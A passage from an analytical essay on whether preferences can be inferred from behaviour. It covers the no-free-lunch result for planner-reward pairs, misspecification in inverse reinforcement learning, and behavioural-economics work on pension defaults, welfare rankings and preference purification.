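Suppose the shortest program for any compatible pair is 100,000 characters long. Adding an instruction to apply that pair's planner to its reward function gives a program for the clerk's policy, perhaps 50 characters longer. Another 50 characters could turn the policy into the indifferent pair, since its planner only has to output the policy and its rewards are all zero. The indifferent pair therefore needs at most 100,100 characters, and the extra 100 don't depend on how complicated the clerk is. The greedy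 pair is just as easy to build, by giving 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, so the length of each degenerate pair is within a small constant of the shortest possible.

It is also hard to tell a sensible account of the clerk from its exact opposite by comparing their simplicity. If (p, R) produces her policy, then so does (−p, −R), where −R reverses all her values and −p reverses whatever values it receives before it plans. The two reversals cancel, just as −3 × −4 equals 3 × 4. Suppose the sensible account is that she likes being at home but exaggerates the danger of leaving first. In the opposite account, she dislikes being at home but plans as if she liked it. The opposite account need not be more complex, despite its extra minus signs, because a planner that looks for the lowest value takes no more characters to write than one that looks for the highest.

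The paper's claim that a reasonable pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones has weaker support. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that a reasonable pair contains a lot of information that isn't in the policy. A reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* thought the submitted version had not justified this assumption, but found the authors' reply convincing.

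One objection to the conjecture is that a reasonable pair, even a very complicated one, may be the shortest description that generates the clerk's behaviour, if something like it actually produces that behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, and an observer who chose the simplest pair would get the right answer. This is possible, but it wouldn't help him much, because he would be relying on a difference of a few characters, and the opposite pair might also differ by only a few characters.

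Differences that small depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Their results apply only to languages in which short programs can perform simple operations, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign. Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. But a programmer would need to know the right account of the clerk before designing a language to favour it.

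Other measures of simplicity are little better. Counting running time as well as length could penalise the greedy pair, whose planner checks the policy once for every available action. But it does not rule out the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself, or the other two pairs if the planner can read the reward function's program and take a shortcut. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but still allows a mixture in which the clerk is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

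### Theories about angels

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares this problem with one in physics. He imagines a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation could favour one theory over the other, but this makes no practical difference because anyone who needs a prediction can use either.

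Someone who wants to do the clerk a favour needs to know which of the three accounts is true. If she is indifferent, nothing he does will matter to her. If she is greedy, he should leave her alone. If she is anti-greedy, he should stop her doing whatever she is about to do, which means taking her home when her colleagues stay and keeping her at the office when they leave. A caretaker who only schedules the heating, like the physicist, doesn't need to know which account is true, because all three give the same hours.

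A commenter on Armstrong's post gives a less artificial example. One observer decides that a man doesn't really want coffee and drinks it only because of some weakness. Another decides that the man really wants heroin, since he would be happy and want more if he tried it, and that he is making a mistake by not trying it. Both observers can predict everything he does, because each combines a different set of wants with a different account of his irrationality.

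The contrast with physics is only partial. Another commenter pointed out that someone who cared about angels might act differently if they believed the angel theory, though that belief would depend on their prior assumptions, not on whether the angels existed. The cases seem to differ in what people use the theories for, since anyone who wants to help the clerk cares what she wants, while few people care about the angels for their own sake.

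That also casts doubt on using simplicity to choose between accounts of her. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) discusses Milton Friedman's advice that scientists choose among equally well-supported hypotheses by criteria such as simplicity. Friedman never explained why they should choose just one, and the paper finds no evident reason for simplicity to guide policy or other decisions. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) keep every reward function that fits the evidence and choose the option with the best worst-case result across them. This is sensible when the evidence leaves only a few candidates. But if the observer allows every planner, no candidate is ever excluded, and the clerk's friend is back to tossing a coin even with this cautious rule.

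### Evidence from inside the clerk

So far the counterfactuals have changed the clerk's surroundings or what she has learned, but not her reward function. One could also ask what she would do if she wanted something else. Suppose leaving became worth 1 to her and staying 0, whatever her colleagues did. The three pairs now make different predictions. The indifferent clerk would carry on as before, the greedy clerk would leave in both situations, and the anti-greedy clerk would stay in both.

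This reply suits the inner-state reading, which treats a preference as a real state of the person with a certain role. But it assumes that something in the clerk corresponds to R, and that an observer could identify it and change it without changing anything else. If a drug makes her go home at six, it may have changed what she wants or calmed her fear of leaving first. The full policy also already covers what she does after taking the drug. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar problem with manipulation. If someone alters a woman's brain and she behaves differently, her new behaviour fits both a rational planner with new values and her old values with a planner that the surgery has overridden.

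Looking at how the clerk reaches her decisions might help to identify the right state. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker and holds a full house, which only a very unlikely hand would beat. Her opponent, Bob, is playing with great confidence, and she calls his bet. She may want his money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two explanations give Alice opposite values, but both lead her to call.

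If Alice were a computer program, an observer could tell the two versions of her apart by reading the code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But reading the code works only if a variable with a name like "chance of winning" stands for her chance of winning. Brain states don't come with names, so a neuroscientist who finds a signal that rises before the clerk goes home needs some reason to treat it as a desire to be home rather than, for example, relief that the others have gone. In theories like Lewis's, that reason is meant to come from the role the state plays, so these theories depend on an account of what preferences do.

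Asking her what she wants would not settle the question by itself, because the policy already includes her answers to every question, and all three pairs reproduce them. The indifferent clerk wants nothing, but she will still say "I'd rather be at home" if the policy specifies it. To use her answer as evidence of what she wants, the friend must assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind, at least in some circumstances.

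*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) states a related proposition. Suppose two possible worlds would produce exactly the same records of a person, but she prefers action A in one and B in the other. A method that uses only the records has the same chance of answering "A" in both worlds, and the same chance of answering "B". These chances add up to at most 1, so the method is right no more than half the time in at least one of the worlds. More records of the same kind don't help. The paper lists three things that could: reliable statements of preference, interventions, and justified restrictions on which worlds are possible. An outside intervention would add nothing for someone who already knows the clerk's full policy, since he knows how she would respond. He would still need grounds for thinking that her statements are reliable or that a restriction is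 justified.

### What a normative assumption can do

Armstrong and Mindermann use "normative assumption" to mean an assumption about a person's planner or reward function that no observation could establish. They compare the need for one to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without another premise.

Suppose the friend assumes that the clerk tells the truth about her wishes when she speaks in private and has nothing to gain. She tells him that she would rather be at home, whether her colleagues stay or leave. Leaving must then be worth more to her than staying in both situations. This rules out the indifferent pair, which values them equally, the greedy pair, which ranks staying above leaving when the others stay, and the anti-greedy pair, which does so when they leave. A planner that ignores her values would still be possible, but only with a reward function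 that puts home first, so the friend might be quite wrong about how she decides and still be right about what she wants.

He can't prove the assumption from her behaviour, because somebody who thought she was always wrong about her own wishes would make all the same predictions. But the assumption isn't arbitrary, since people make similar ones about each other all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share some of these assumptions, given how often they agree about one another's mistakes. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would make it possible to infer the rest.

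Another approach is to learn the planner from cases in which the rewards are known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that did this using examples of reward functions and the policies they led to. The friend might watch the clerk play a game for money, work out how she turns rewards into choices, and apply the same planner to her evenings. He must assume that money is all she cares about in the game, and that she plans her evenings the way she plans her play. The first assumption is about what she values, so he still needs a normative assumption.

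### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

An observer who wants to infer preferences from behaviour has to assume some planner, and that planner will never be exactly right. According to premise 4, inferred preferences are only as good as the model used to infer them. How much does a small error in that model distort the inferred preferences?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this question from that of ambiguity. Even someone who has the right planner may find that several reward functions fit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows how far this goes for a standard planner. Behaviour determines the reward function only up to a "potential", a number Φ(s) for each situation s. If r is the reward for moving from situation s to s′, and β is the weight on next year's rewards, then

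r + βΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

leads to the same behaviour as r. The shopkeeper's two sets of costs differ in this way, with β = 0.95, Φ = −20 when she is in business and Φ = 0 when she isn't. The reward for closing, for example, changes from 0 to 0 − (−20) = 20, which is what she gets for the fittings.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find this kind of ambiguity in both economics and machine learning. It is fairly mild, since reward functions related by a potential rank all policies the same way as long as the environment and β stay the same, but an error in the planner can be worse.

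A wrong assumption about how a person chooses can also be hard to notice. The standard planner in this research is noisily rational, meaning that people choose better options more often, following the formula McFadden used for commuters. Suppose the clerk stays on 73% of the evenings when her colleagues stay. The formula fits if staying is worth 1 more to her than leaving, since exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)) is about 0.73. If she stayed on 99% of them, a difference of 4.6 would fit equally well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that this kind of model can fit any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen. If the person doesn't choose that way, the model still produces a definite reward function, but it may not be hers. The clerk may be staying only because she fears a penalty that doesn't exist, and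 the perfect fit at 73% wouldn't reveal this.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how the error in the inferred reward depends on the error in the model of the person. Their first result covers actions that vary continuously, like the amount of force on a lever. For any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a possible person who differs from the model as little as you like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. They construct this person by changing the model at exactly the actions the observer saw, and they doubt that this would occur in practice.

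Their second result limits the error under an extra condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more popular again. Then the expected squared error in the reward is at most

(2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the model's choices differ on average from the person's, and c is larger the more strongly the condition holds. Halving D halves the limit. Hong and colleagues admit that some simple navigation problems break the condition.

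In one of their experiments, simulated players crossed a grid towards a goal of unknown value and could settle for a smaller reward on the way. Some players were short-sighted, and others underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction. In another experiment, ten people tried to land a spacecraft in a video game, and the unknown reward was the position of the landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. In every test, the inferred reward became more accurate as the model came closer to the players' behaviour. These results are encouraging, but each task had only one unknown number, and the "real" human policy in the spacecraft game was a computer's imitation of the ten players combined.

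Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. They object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions. Two reward functions with tiny values can be close in this sense and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate use a distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, that is zero only if both reward functions rank all policies alike. By this measure, an observer who is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, or about how actions change the situation, has no guarantee of an error below 0.5. Skalse and Abate describe reward functions that far apart as nearly unrelated.

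Suppose the shopkeeper now owns premises that she could sell for 5,000, either now or in a year, and is just willing to keep the shop for the extra year. If money next year is worth 95% of money today, the delay costs her 250. The shop brings in 230, so the observer concludes that she enjoys running it, by an amount worth 20. But if the right figure is 96%, the delay costs only 200, which implies that she dislikes running it, by an amount worth 30. An error of one percentage point leads the observer to mistake dislike for enjoyment because it applies to the sale price, which is much larger than the amount the observer wants to measure.

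Some errors do no such harm. If the observer is wrong about how noisy a person's choices are, he gets the size of her values wrong but not their order. If the clerk's choices are half as noisy as he assumes, he infers that staying is worth 1 more to her than leaving, when the true difference is 0.5. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms this. It also shows that if a slightly mistaken person behaves just as someone with nearly the same values would, what a learner infers from her carries over to new environments about as well as her own behaviour does. This result applies to someone who has slightly misunderstood a task, but an observer can't tell from behaviour alone that the clerk's mistakes are of this kind.

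These findings conflict less than they seem to. Skalse and Abate ask what an observer can guarantee for every possible reward function, and they accept that the observer might do better by ruling some out in advance. Hong and colleagues ask what tends to happen with ordinary biases in particular tasks. Premise 4 is compatible with both findings, but it needs to be more precise, because inferred preferences can be much less accurate than the model used to infer them. Which part of the model is wrong matters more than how closely the whole model matches behaviour.

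The kind of irrationality an observer assumes is one such part. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that assuming the wrong kind harmed the observer's inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she can't see the larger one further away. An observer who thinks she is noisily rational concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much to her as the larger one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even the earlier work that models people's shortcomings assumes their policy stays the same over time, which isn't true of someone still learning a job.

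Beliefs are another part of the model. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner that infers rewards from comparisons between courses of action when some facts are hidden. The learner has to estimate what it was reasonable to believe at each step. Errors in those estimates add to the usual error in the reward from limited data, and more comparisons alone would not remove this added error. The learner also cannot simply infer the missing beliefs from behaviour, since *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's beliefs about the world as only partly identifiable from what it does.

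Inferred rewards can still be useful. Rawat and Rust report that researchers used 110 million trips on Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that the recommended routes improved by 16–24% on a measure of overall quality. The researchers could check their routes against those that travellers took. But if many cyclists avoid a hill because they overestimate how steep it is, a map that matches their choices will keep sending them on a longer route.

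## Telling preferences apart from mistakes

If the map's designers knew how much cyclists overestimate the hill, they could correct for it and suggest the shorter route. Behavioural economists, who study how people's choices depart from the standard theory, have tried to do the same for much bigger decisions. They model people's mistakes, remove the effects, and treat what is left as people's preferences.

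### One pension plan, two defaults

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied the 401(k) plan at a large American health care and insurance company. A 401(k) is a pension into which employees pay part of their salary. Until April 1998, new employees had to fill in a form or make a phone call to join. From then on, the company enrolled new employees automatically unless they opted out, and put 3% of their pay into a cautious investment fund. They could leave the plan or change the rate or the fund at any time.

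Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, when both groups had been at the company for 3 to 15 months. The participation rate was 37% among those who had to ask to join and 86% among those who had to opt out. The company had also stopped making recruits wait a year before they could join, but this seems to have mattered little. After 15 to 27 months at the company, the participation rate was almost the same, about 49%, for employees who had to wait and those who didn't.

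The default also affected how much people saved. About three quarters of the participants whom the company had enrolled paid in exactly 3%, compared with around a tenth of the participants hired earlier. Some of those the company enrolled would otherwise have saved nothing, but Madrian and Shea calculate that about 12% of the new recruits were paying 3% but would probably have joined anyway and chosen another rate.

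An observer who took these choices at face value would conclude that most of the first group did not want a pension and nearly all of the second group did, although the two groups were much alike. Madrian and Shea suggest that this happened because many people put off dealing with their pension and many took the default as advice from the company. An employee who never gets round to the form may be failing to do what she wants, but one who follows what she takes to be good advice has changed her beliefs and may be making no mistake.

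### Employees whom the default does not move

*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) starts with the employees who would make the same choice under either default. Nobody can identify them individually, because each employee faces only one default, but it is possible to work out how many there are and what they choose.

Suppose 40% of employees enrol when they have to opt in and 86% when they have to opt out. The 40% went to the trouble of asking, so they would presumably also have stayed in if the company had enrolled them. The 14% who opted out went to the trouble of refusing, so they would presumably not have asked to join. That makes 54% whom the default doesn't move, and 40 out of 54, or 74%, of them prefer to be in the plan. If Y(0) is the share who enrol when they must opt in and Y(1) the share who enrol when they must opt out, the formula is

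Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)) = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.14) ≈ 0.74.

It depends on four assumptions:

- Whether an employee would rather be in the plan does not depend on which default she faces.
- The two groups are alike, so any difference in enrolment comes from the default.
- An employee who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers what she chooses.
- The default never puts anyone off. Nobody would ask to join but then opt out if the company had enrolled her.

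Researchers could in principle test by observation whether the groups are alike and whether making an option the default puts anyone off it. The other two assumptions define what counts as a preference, so they are normative, and both are open to doubt. An employee who always puts this month's spending first might stay out of the plan under either default and regret it at seventy. The method would record that she prefers to stay out. Goldin and Reck accept this, and say that their method removes only the mistakes that the default causes.

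The assumption that preferences don't depend on the default is doubtful if employees treat the default as advice. Goldin and Reck reply that, in that case, employees who had joined under the old rules should have switched to the 3% rate when the company made it the default for new employees, and they did not. This is some evidence that employees don't treat the default as advice, though new employees may be more likely to follow a suggestion than people who have already chosen a rate.

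Using data from the same company, Goldin and Reck report that 49.1% of employees enrolled under the old default and 85.9% under the new one. On these figures, 63.2% of employees would make the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of those prefer to enrol. Some employees may have a sensible reason not to enrol, since they keep the company's contributions only if they stay at the company for two years. The estimates are consistent with this, because the groups in which fewer people preferred to enrol were largely those in which more people left before then.

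### What the others prefer

In the example with round figures, the remaining 46% would be in the plan under one default and out of it under the other, so their choices don't show which they prefer. The share of the workforce that prefers to enrol could be anywhere from 40%, if all of them would rather stay out, to 86%, if all of them would rather be in. To narrow that range, an economist has to assume something about how these people compare with the rest.

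Goldin and Reck try several such assumptions on the company's data:

| Assumption about employees whom the default moves | Share of them who prefer to enrol (%) | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100 | 49.1 to 85.9 |
| They have the same preferences as everyone else | 77.7 | 77.7 |
| They have the same preferences as unmoved employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9 | 75.0 |
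| They are the ones with least at stake | 56.1 | 69.2 |

The last row comes from a model in which making an active choice takes effort, and people do it only if getting the option they prefer matters enough to them. The second row is hard to believe, since the groups of employees whom the default moved least were also the keenest to enrol. But we can't tell from the data which of the last two rows is right, and their estimates for the people whose preferences were in question differ by almost 15 percentage points. Goldin and Reck can say even less if making an option the default might put some people off it. They can then conclude only that at least 35% of all employees prefer to enrol, although 49% do so even when they have to ask.

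An experiment might help. Suppose the company offers some recruits help with understanding the plan, and 46% of them enrol when they must opt in and 80% when they must opt out, compared with 40% and 86% without help. The gap between the defaults has shrunk from 46 points to 34, so the help has led 12% of recruits to choose for themselves. Enrolment under the opt-in rule has risen by 6 points, so half of that 12% prefer to enrol. This works only if the help makes people choose more carefully without changing what they want, and an adviser who is keen on pensions could easily change what they want as well.

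Each row of the table adds something to the model of the employees, such as how much effort a form takes or who is likely to avoid it. Premise 4, that inferred preferences are only as good as the model behind them, clearly holds here because the observed choices are the same in every row.

### Setting suspect choices aside

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to give advice about what is good for people without looking for preferences behind their choices. They describe each choice by its options and the conditions in which the person chooses, such as the default, the time of day or the wording. They rank option x above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions.

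This ranking can't be circular. Suppose x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x. Faced with all three, the person could not choose any of them, because an option ranked above it would also be available, yet she has to choose one. The ranking can have gaps, however, and it has one for every employee whose choice depends on the default. She ends up in the plan under one default and out of it under another, though both options are open to her each time, so neither ranks above the other. Bernheim and Rangel advise policymakers "to live with whatever ambiguity remains".

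An economist could close the gap by treating a pension she asked for and a pension the company gave her as different options, much as the visitor's tea became a different option when his friend also offered cocaine. Bernheim and Rangel object that her choices would then be no guide to someone who has to decide for her. If she would choose a red car over a green one, someone buying the car for her can use that preference, because the car is red whoever chooses it, but a pension she asked for is no longer an option once someone else decides.

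They also close some gaps by disregarding choices that a person made when she misunderstood her options. They define a mistake as a choice made in suspect conditions that conflicts with what the person chooses in other conditions. The error is in how she understands the options, rather than in what she picks given that understanding. Suppose a man chooses x when he hears the alternatives described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or he is blind, the first choice is the better guide to what he prefers. Similarly, when an American visitor to Britain looks left, sees no cars, and steps in front of a bus, his choice doesn't show that he wanted to be hit, because he thought the road was clear.

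This seems right about the pedestrian, but it depends on knowing that he looked the wrong way and what he would have done if he had seen the bus. Bernheim and Rangel suggest using evidence about attention, memory and the brain to decide which choices are suspect, which amounts to a partial model of the person. They would use that evidence only to discard suspect choices, never to replace them with a theory of what the person ought to want, except in extreme cases such as dementia.

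In the pension case, it is unclear which choices to remove. A recruit who throws the company's letter away unread pays no more attention under one default than under the other. If an economist sets aside both of her choices, none remain from which to infer her preference.

Choices about the future raise a similar difficulty. Someone may choose fruit for tomorrow but choose cake when tomorrow comes. One could say that she judges her interests better in advance, or that she can appreciate what the cake is worth only when it is in front of her. Bernheim and Rangel point out that asking her today which choice should count does not help, because she would also be giving that answer in advance.

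### Inferring the mistakes as well

A more ambitious approach infers both people's preferences and their mistakes from the same choices. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) count an action as a mistake if the person would not have taken it had she been able to assess all its likely consequences. To detect mistakes, they assume something about what the person wants and work out from her choices what she must believe.

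Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads three times. A gambler can choose between a ticket that pays 100 if the next toss is tails and one that pays 110 if it is heads, and he takes the first. If he cares only about money and prefers more of it, he must think tails is more likely. An observer who knows the coin is fair can say that the gambler made a mistake and that, with the right belief, he would have taken the other ticket. But if the gambler enjoys betting on tails, he may know that the chances are equal and have made no mistake. He takes the same ticket in both cases, so the observer found a mistake only by assuming that the gambler doesn't care which side comes up.

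That assumption is reasonable for most gamblers, and reasonable assumptions can take an observer quite a long way. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that infers preferences, false beliefs and one kind of inconsistency together. They wanted machines that learn what people value to allow for the ways in which people go wrong. The program starts with a range of possible people, each with certain values, beliefs and biases. It works out how each of them would behave and then applies Bayes' rule:

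P(values, beliefs, biases | choices) ∝ P(choices | values, beliefs, biases) × P(values, beliefs, biases).

A combination becomes more probable if it was plausible to begin with and would have made the observed choices likely.

In one example, a man walks through a town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. Instead of going to the nearer branch, he heads towards the café and eats at the other branch, which is on the way. If he had simply wanted a donut, he would have gone to the nearer branch. He may not have known about it, or he may have set out for the café and given in to temptation.

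The program represents temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which something worth v after a delay of d is worth v / (1 + kd) now, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and invented figures, a meal at the café is worth 8 and a donut 4. The café is six minutes away, the nearer donut shop three, and the donut shop on the way to the café four. At the start, the café is worth 8/7, or about 1.14, and the nearer donut 4/4 = 1, so he sets out for the café. At the door of the second donut shop, a donut is worth 4 and the café, still two minutes away, is worth 8/3, or about 2.67, so he goes in. An observer who allows for temptation can conclude that he values the café twice as much as a donut, while one who ignores it would conclude that he likes donuts best and is careless about distance. If he had taken a longer route that avoided the donut shop, that would suggest he knew his own weakness.

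Evans and his colleagues also showed such choices to human participants. Like the program, the participants explained the choices by systematic errors, and they seemed to allow for these errors when they judged what the person preferred. This supports the program as an account of how people interpret each other, though the participants and the program could share a mistaken assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any preferences are compatible with a person's behaviour. The program still gets a definite answer because its makers consider only a few kinds of error. They also have to decide that the impatience at the shop door is an error, though someone else might call it a stronger liking for donuts.

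### A rational agent inside a shell

All these methods subtract something from people's choices, which raises the question of what should be left. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that much of this research assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, but the shell, which contains the person's inattention, bad memory and weak will, distorts them before they become choices. Purifying someone's preferences means removing these distortions to find out what the inner agent wants.

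Sometimes a detail that seems irrelevant changes what people choose. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug would typically sell it for $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at only $3.12. Both groups could go home with a mug or with money, so nothing important seems to explain the difference. But the difference doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another experiment, office workers chose a snack for the following week, and they picked unhealthy ones more often if they chose late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungry. The time of the order doesn't seem like a good reason to eat a chocolate bar a week later, but that doesn't tell us whether the worker would really rather have an apple.

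Psychologists sometimes describe such preferences as constructed, meaning that the person has no ready-made answer and forms one when the question comes up, partly from whatever stands out at the time.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the use of defaults in public policy, judge decisions by what people would choose if they paid full attention and had "complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities, and complete self-control". Infante and colleagues test this standard with a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and willpower. SuperReasoner knows what the cake would do to his arteries and how much he would enjoy it. He still has to weigh pleasure against health, and calculation may not settle how. If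 nothing else does either, he may take whatever is at the front, as Joe would, without any error of reasoning. Correcting Joe's mistakes would then not make his choice any less dependent on the layout.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had made a related complaint twenty years earlier. He argued that if inconsistent choices need a psychological explanation, so do consistent ones. The picture of the inner agent offers a psychological explanation only for the shell and assumes that the agent inside is rational.

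### Whether sound reasoning would settle the choice

Hausman, who endorses purification as a way of measuring people's welfare, explains what the inner reasoning would be. He thinks preferences are judgements that take in everything relevant to a choice. If the position of the cake is irrelevant, nobody can soundly judge the cake better than the fruit when the cake is at the front and worse when it is at the back. A preference that changes with the layout would then be a kind of contradiction, so it makes sense to speak of correcting it.

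Infante and colleagues reply that, as Hausman himself accepts, sound reasoning may not rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner may therefore hold no judgement about cake and fruit, rather than two contradictory ones, and go by his inclination. If rationality required him to rank everything, he would have to make up a ranking, and there would be no reason to think that Joe had held it all along.

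The statistician Leonard Savage once corrected his own preferences in this way. One choice was between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The other was between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Like many people, he preferred the certain sum in the first case and the larger prize in the second. Write u for the value of $500,000 and U for that of $2,500,000, and count nothing as 0. Under expected utility theory, the first preference means that

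u > 0.10U + 0.89u, and so 0.11u > 0.10U.

The second means that 0.10U > 0.11u. They can't both be right.

Savage imagined settling the gambles by drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets. Only eleven of them made any difference to his choice, so he asked himself whether, if one of those came up, he would give up a sure $500,000 for a ten in eleven chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he reversed his second preference and said that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues don't object to that, but they see no reason why his feeling about the new question should override his feelings about the original gambles. Someone else might trust her liking for the larger prize and revise the first choice instead, since the theory rules out holding both preferences together but doesn't determine which one to give up.

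Other people share Savage's wish to be consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that broke those rules. Many wanted to follow the rules and changed their choices to fit. Their inconsistency was a mistake by their own standards, which one would not expect from Infante and colleagues' examples. But a person can learn from a rule of consistency that something has to change without finding out what she preferred before she changed it.

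The objection is strongest against methods that correct choices by formula. One group of economists proposed that a doctor could choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using the patient's earlier answers about hypothetical treatments. Their method would fit cumulative prospect theory, which allows for distorted probability weights, to those answers and then replace the distorted weights with the true probabilities. Infante and colleagues ask where the patient's error was supposed to be. People who answer such questions have just read the probabilities and could repeat them correctly if asked. Their answers look like mistakes about the probabilities only if one assumes that they were trying to calculate expected utility.

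Infante and colleagues don't think the doctor should throw the answers away. She has to decide somehow, and she may tidy up the answers to fit a model she can use. They call this regularisation. A researcher studying unemployment might do the same by recording one home address for each job seeker, although some have two and some have none. The difference is that the researcher doesn't claim to have found out where a person with two homes really lives.

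They also accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell identical gas at different prices, customers often fail to pick the cheapest supplier because the tariffs are complicated. We can safely assume that those customers would rather pay less, so we can rank the suppliers by price, but we can't rank cake and fruit that way.

### Which part of the person holds the preference

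In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz uses two models with the same mathematics to explain why even a good account of how someone decides might not show whether they have an inner ranking.

A diner slightly prefers the eggplant to the Xi'an noodles. Then she notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she has always thought less tasty than Xi'an noodles, and she starts to lean towards the Xi'an noodles. An option she was never going to choose has changed her choice between the other two. Experiments have found this pattern many times.

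On what Aronowitz calls the structural model, you have a fixed and consistent ranking of dishes, but each time you consult it you get only a noisy sample. The Lanzhou noodles help because the Xi'an noodles are clearly better than them, so the Xi'an noodles are probably quite good. Your preferences haven't changed, but you have more evidence about what they are. On the dispositional model, the sampling works the same way, but there is no ranking behind it. Your preference is the tendency to produce those samples. Aronowitz compares this to a board of evenly spaced pegs through which balls fall and pile up in a bell curve, although nothing in the board represents a bell curve.

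The two models predict the same choices by the same steps, but only one of them counts some of those choices as mistakes. If you have a fixed ranking of dishes, ordering a lower-ranked one is an understandable mistake, and an economist could hope to remove the noise. If your preference is the tendency itself, the same choice reflects your preference. Your preferences are then less consistent than a fixed ranking would be, but you act on them more faithfully.

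Aronowitz argues that decision theory can't settle this because it describes what an ideal agent would choose but not her inner parts. Brain research can't settle it alone either, since a scientist would first need to know what makes something in a brain count as a ranking of dishes. Simplicity helps in extreme cases. If someone orders the same dish whatever else is on the menu, a fixed ranking is a simple explanation, but if her orders follow no clear pattern, a hidden ranking she can hardly ever see explains very little. Most people are somewhere in between. Aronowitz concludes that settling the question also requires partly normative standards, such as how efficient or coherent a limited creature ought to be.

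This is a problem for finding preferences by subtracting noise, because what is subtracted is noise only if the fixed ranking exists. It also bears on premise 2, that "preference" gets its meaning from its role in a model of a person, because in Aronowitz's case two different parts of one model could each be called a preference.

### Preferences with gaps

Infante and colleagues show that removing people's mistakes won't always reveal a complete ranking that doesn't depend on context. But the five premises require only that preferences play some part in a model of a person, and preferences can do that even if they are incomplete or depend on context.

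In one possible model, Joe prefers both cake and fruit to liver wherever they are on the counter, has no settled ranking of cake and fruit, and takes whatever is nearest when he has no ranking. This model predicts his lunches, including in situations that haven't occurred. For example, it implies that he would walk to the far end of the counter to avoid liver but wouldn't bother to do so to get cake instead of fruit. It explains some of his choices by his preferences and others by where the cafeteria director put the trays. It doesn't settle whether Joe really prefers cake to fruit, which is a merit if SuperReasoner couldn't settle it either.

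The methods for removing mistakes are still useful in such a model, provided that the person wants something that the mistake works against. The pedestrian wants to reach the other side of the road alive, and the energy customer wants to keep her money. Both would say so in almost any circumstances, and an observer can establish this without assuming that they have preferences about everything else.

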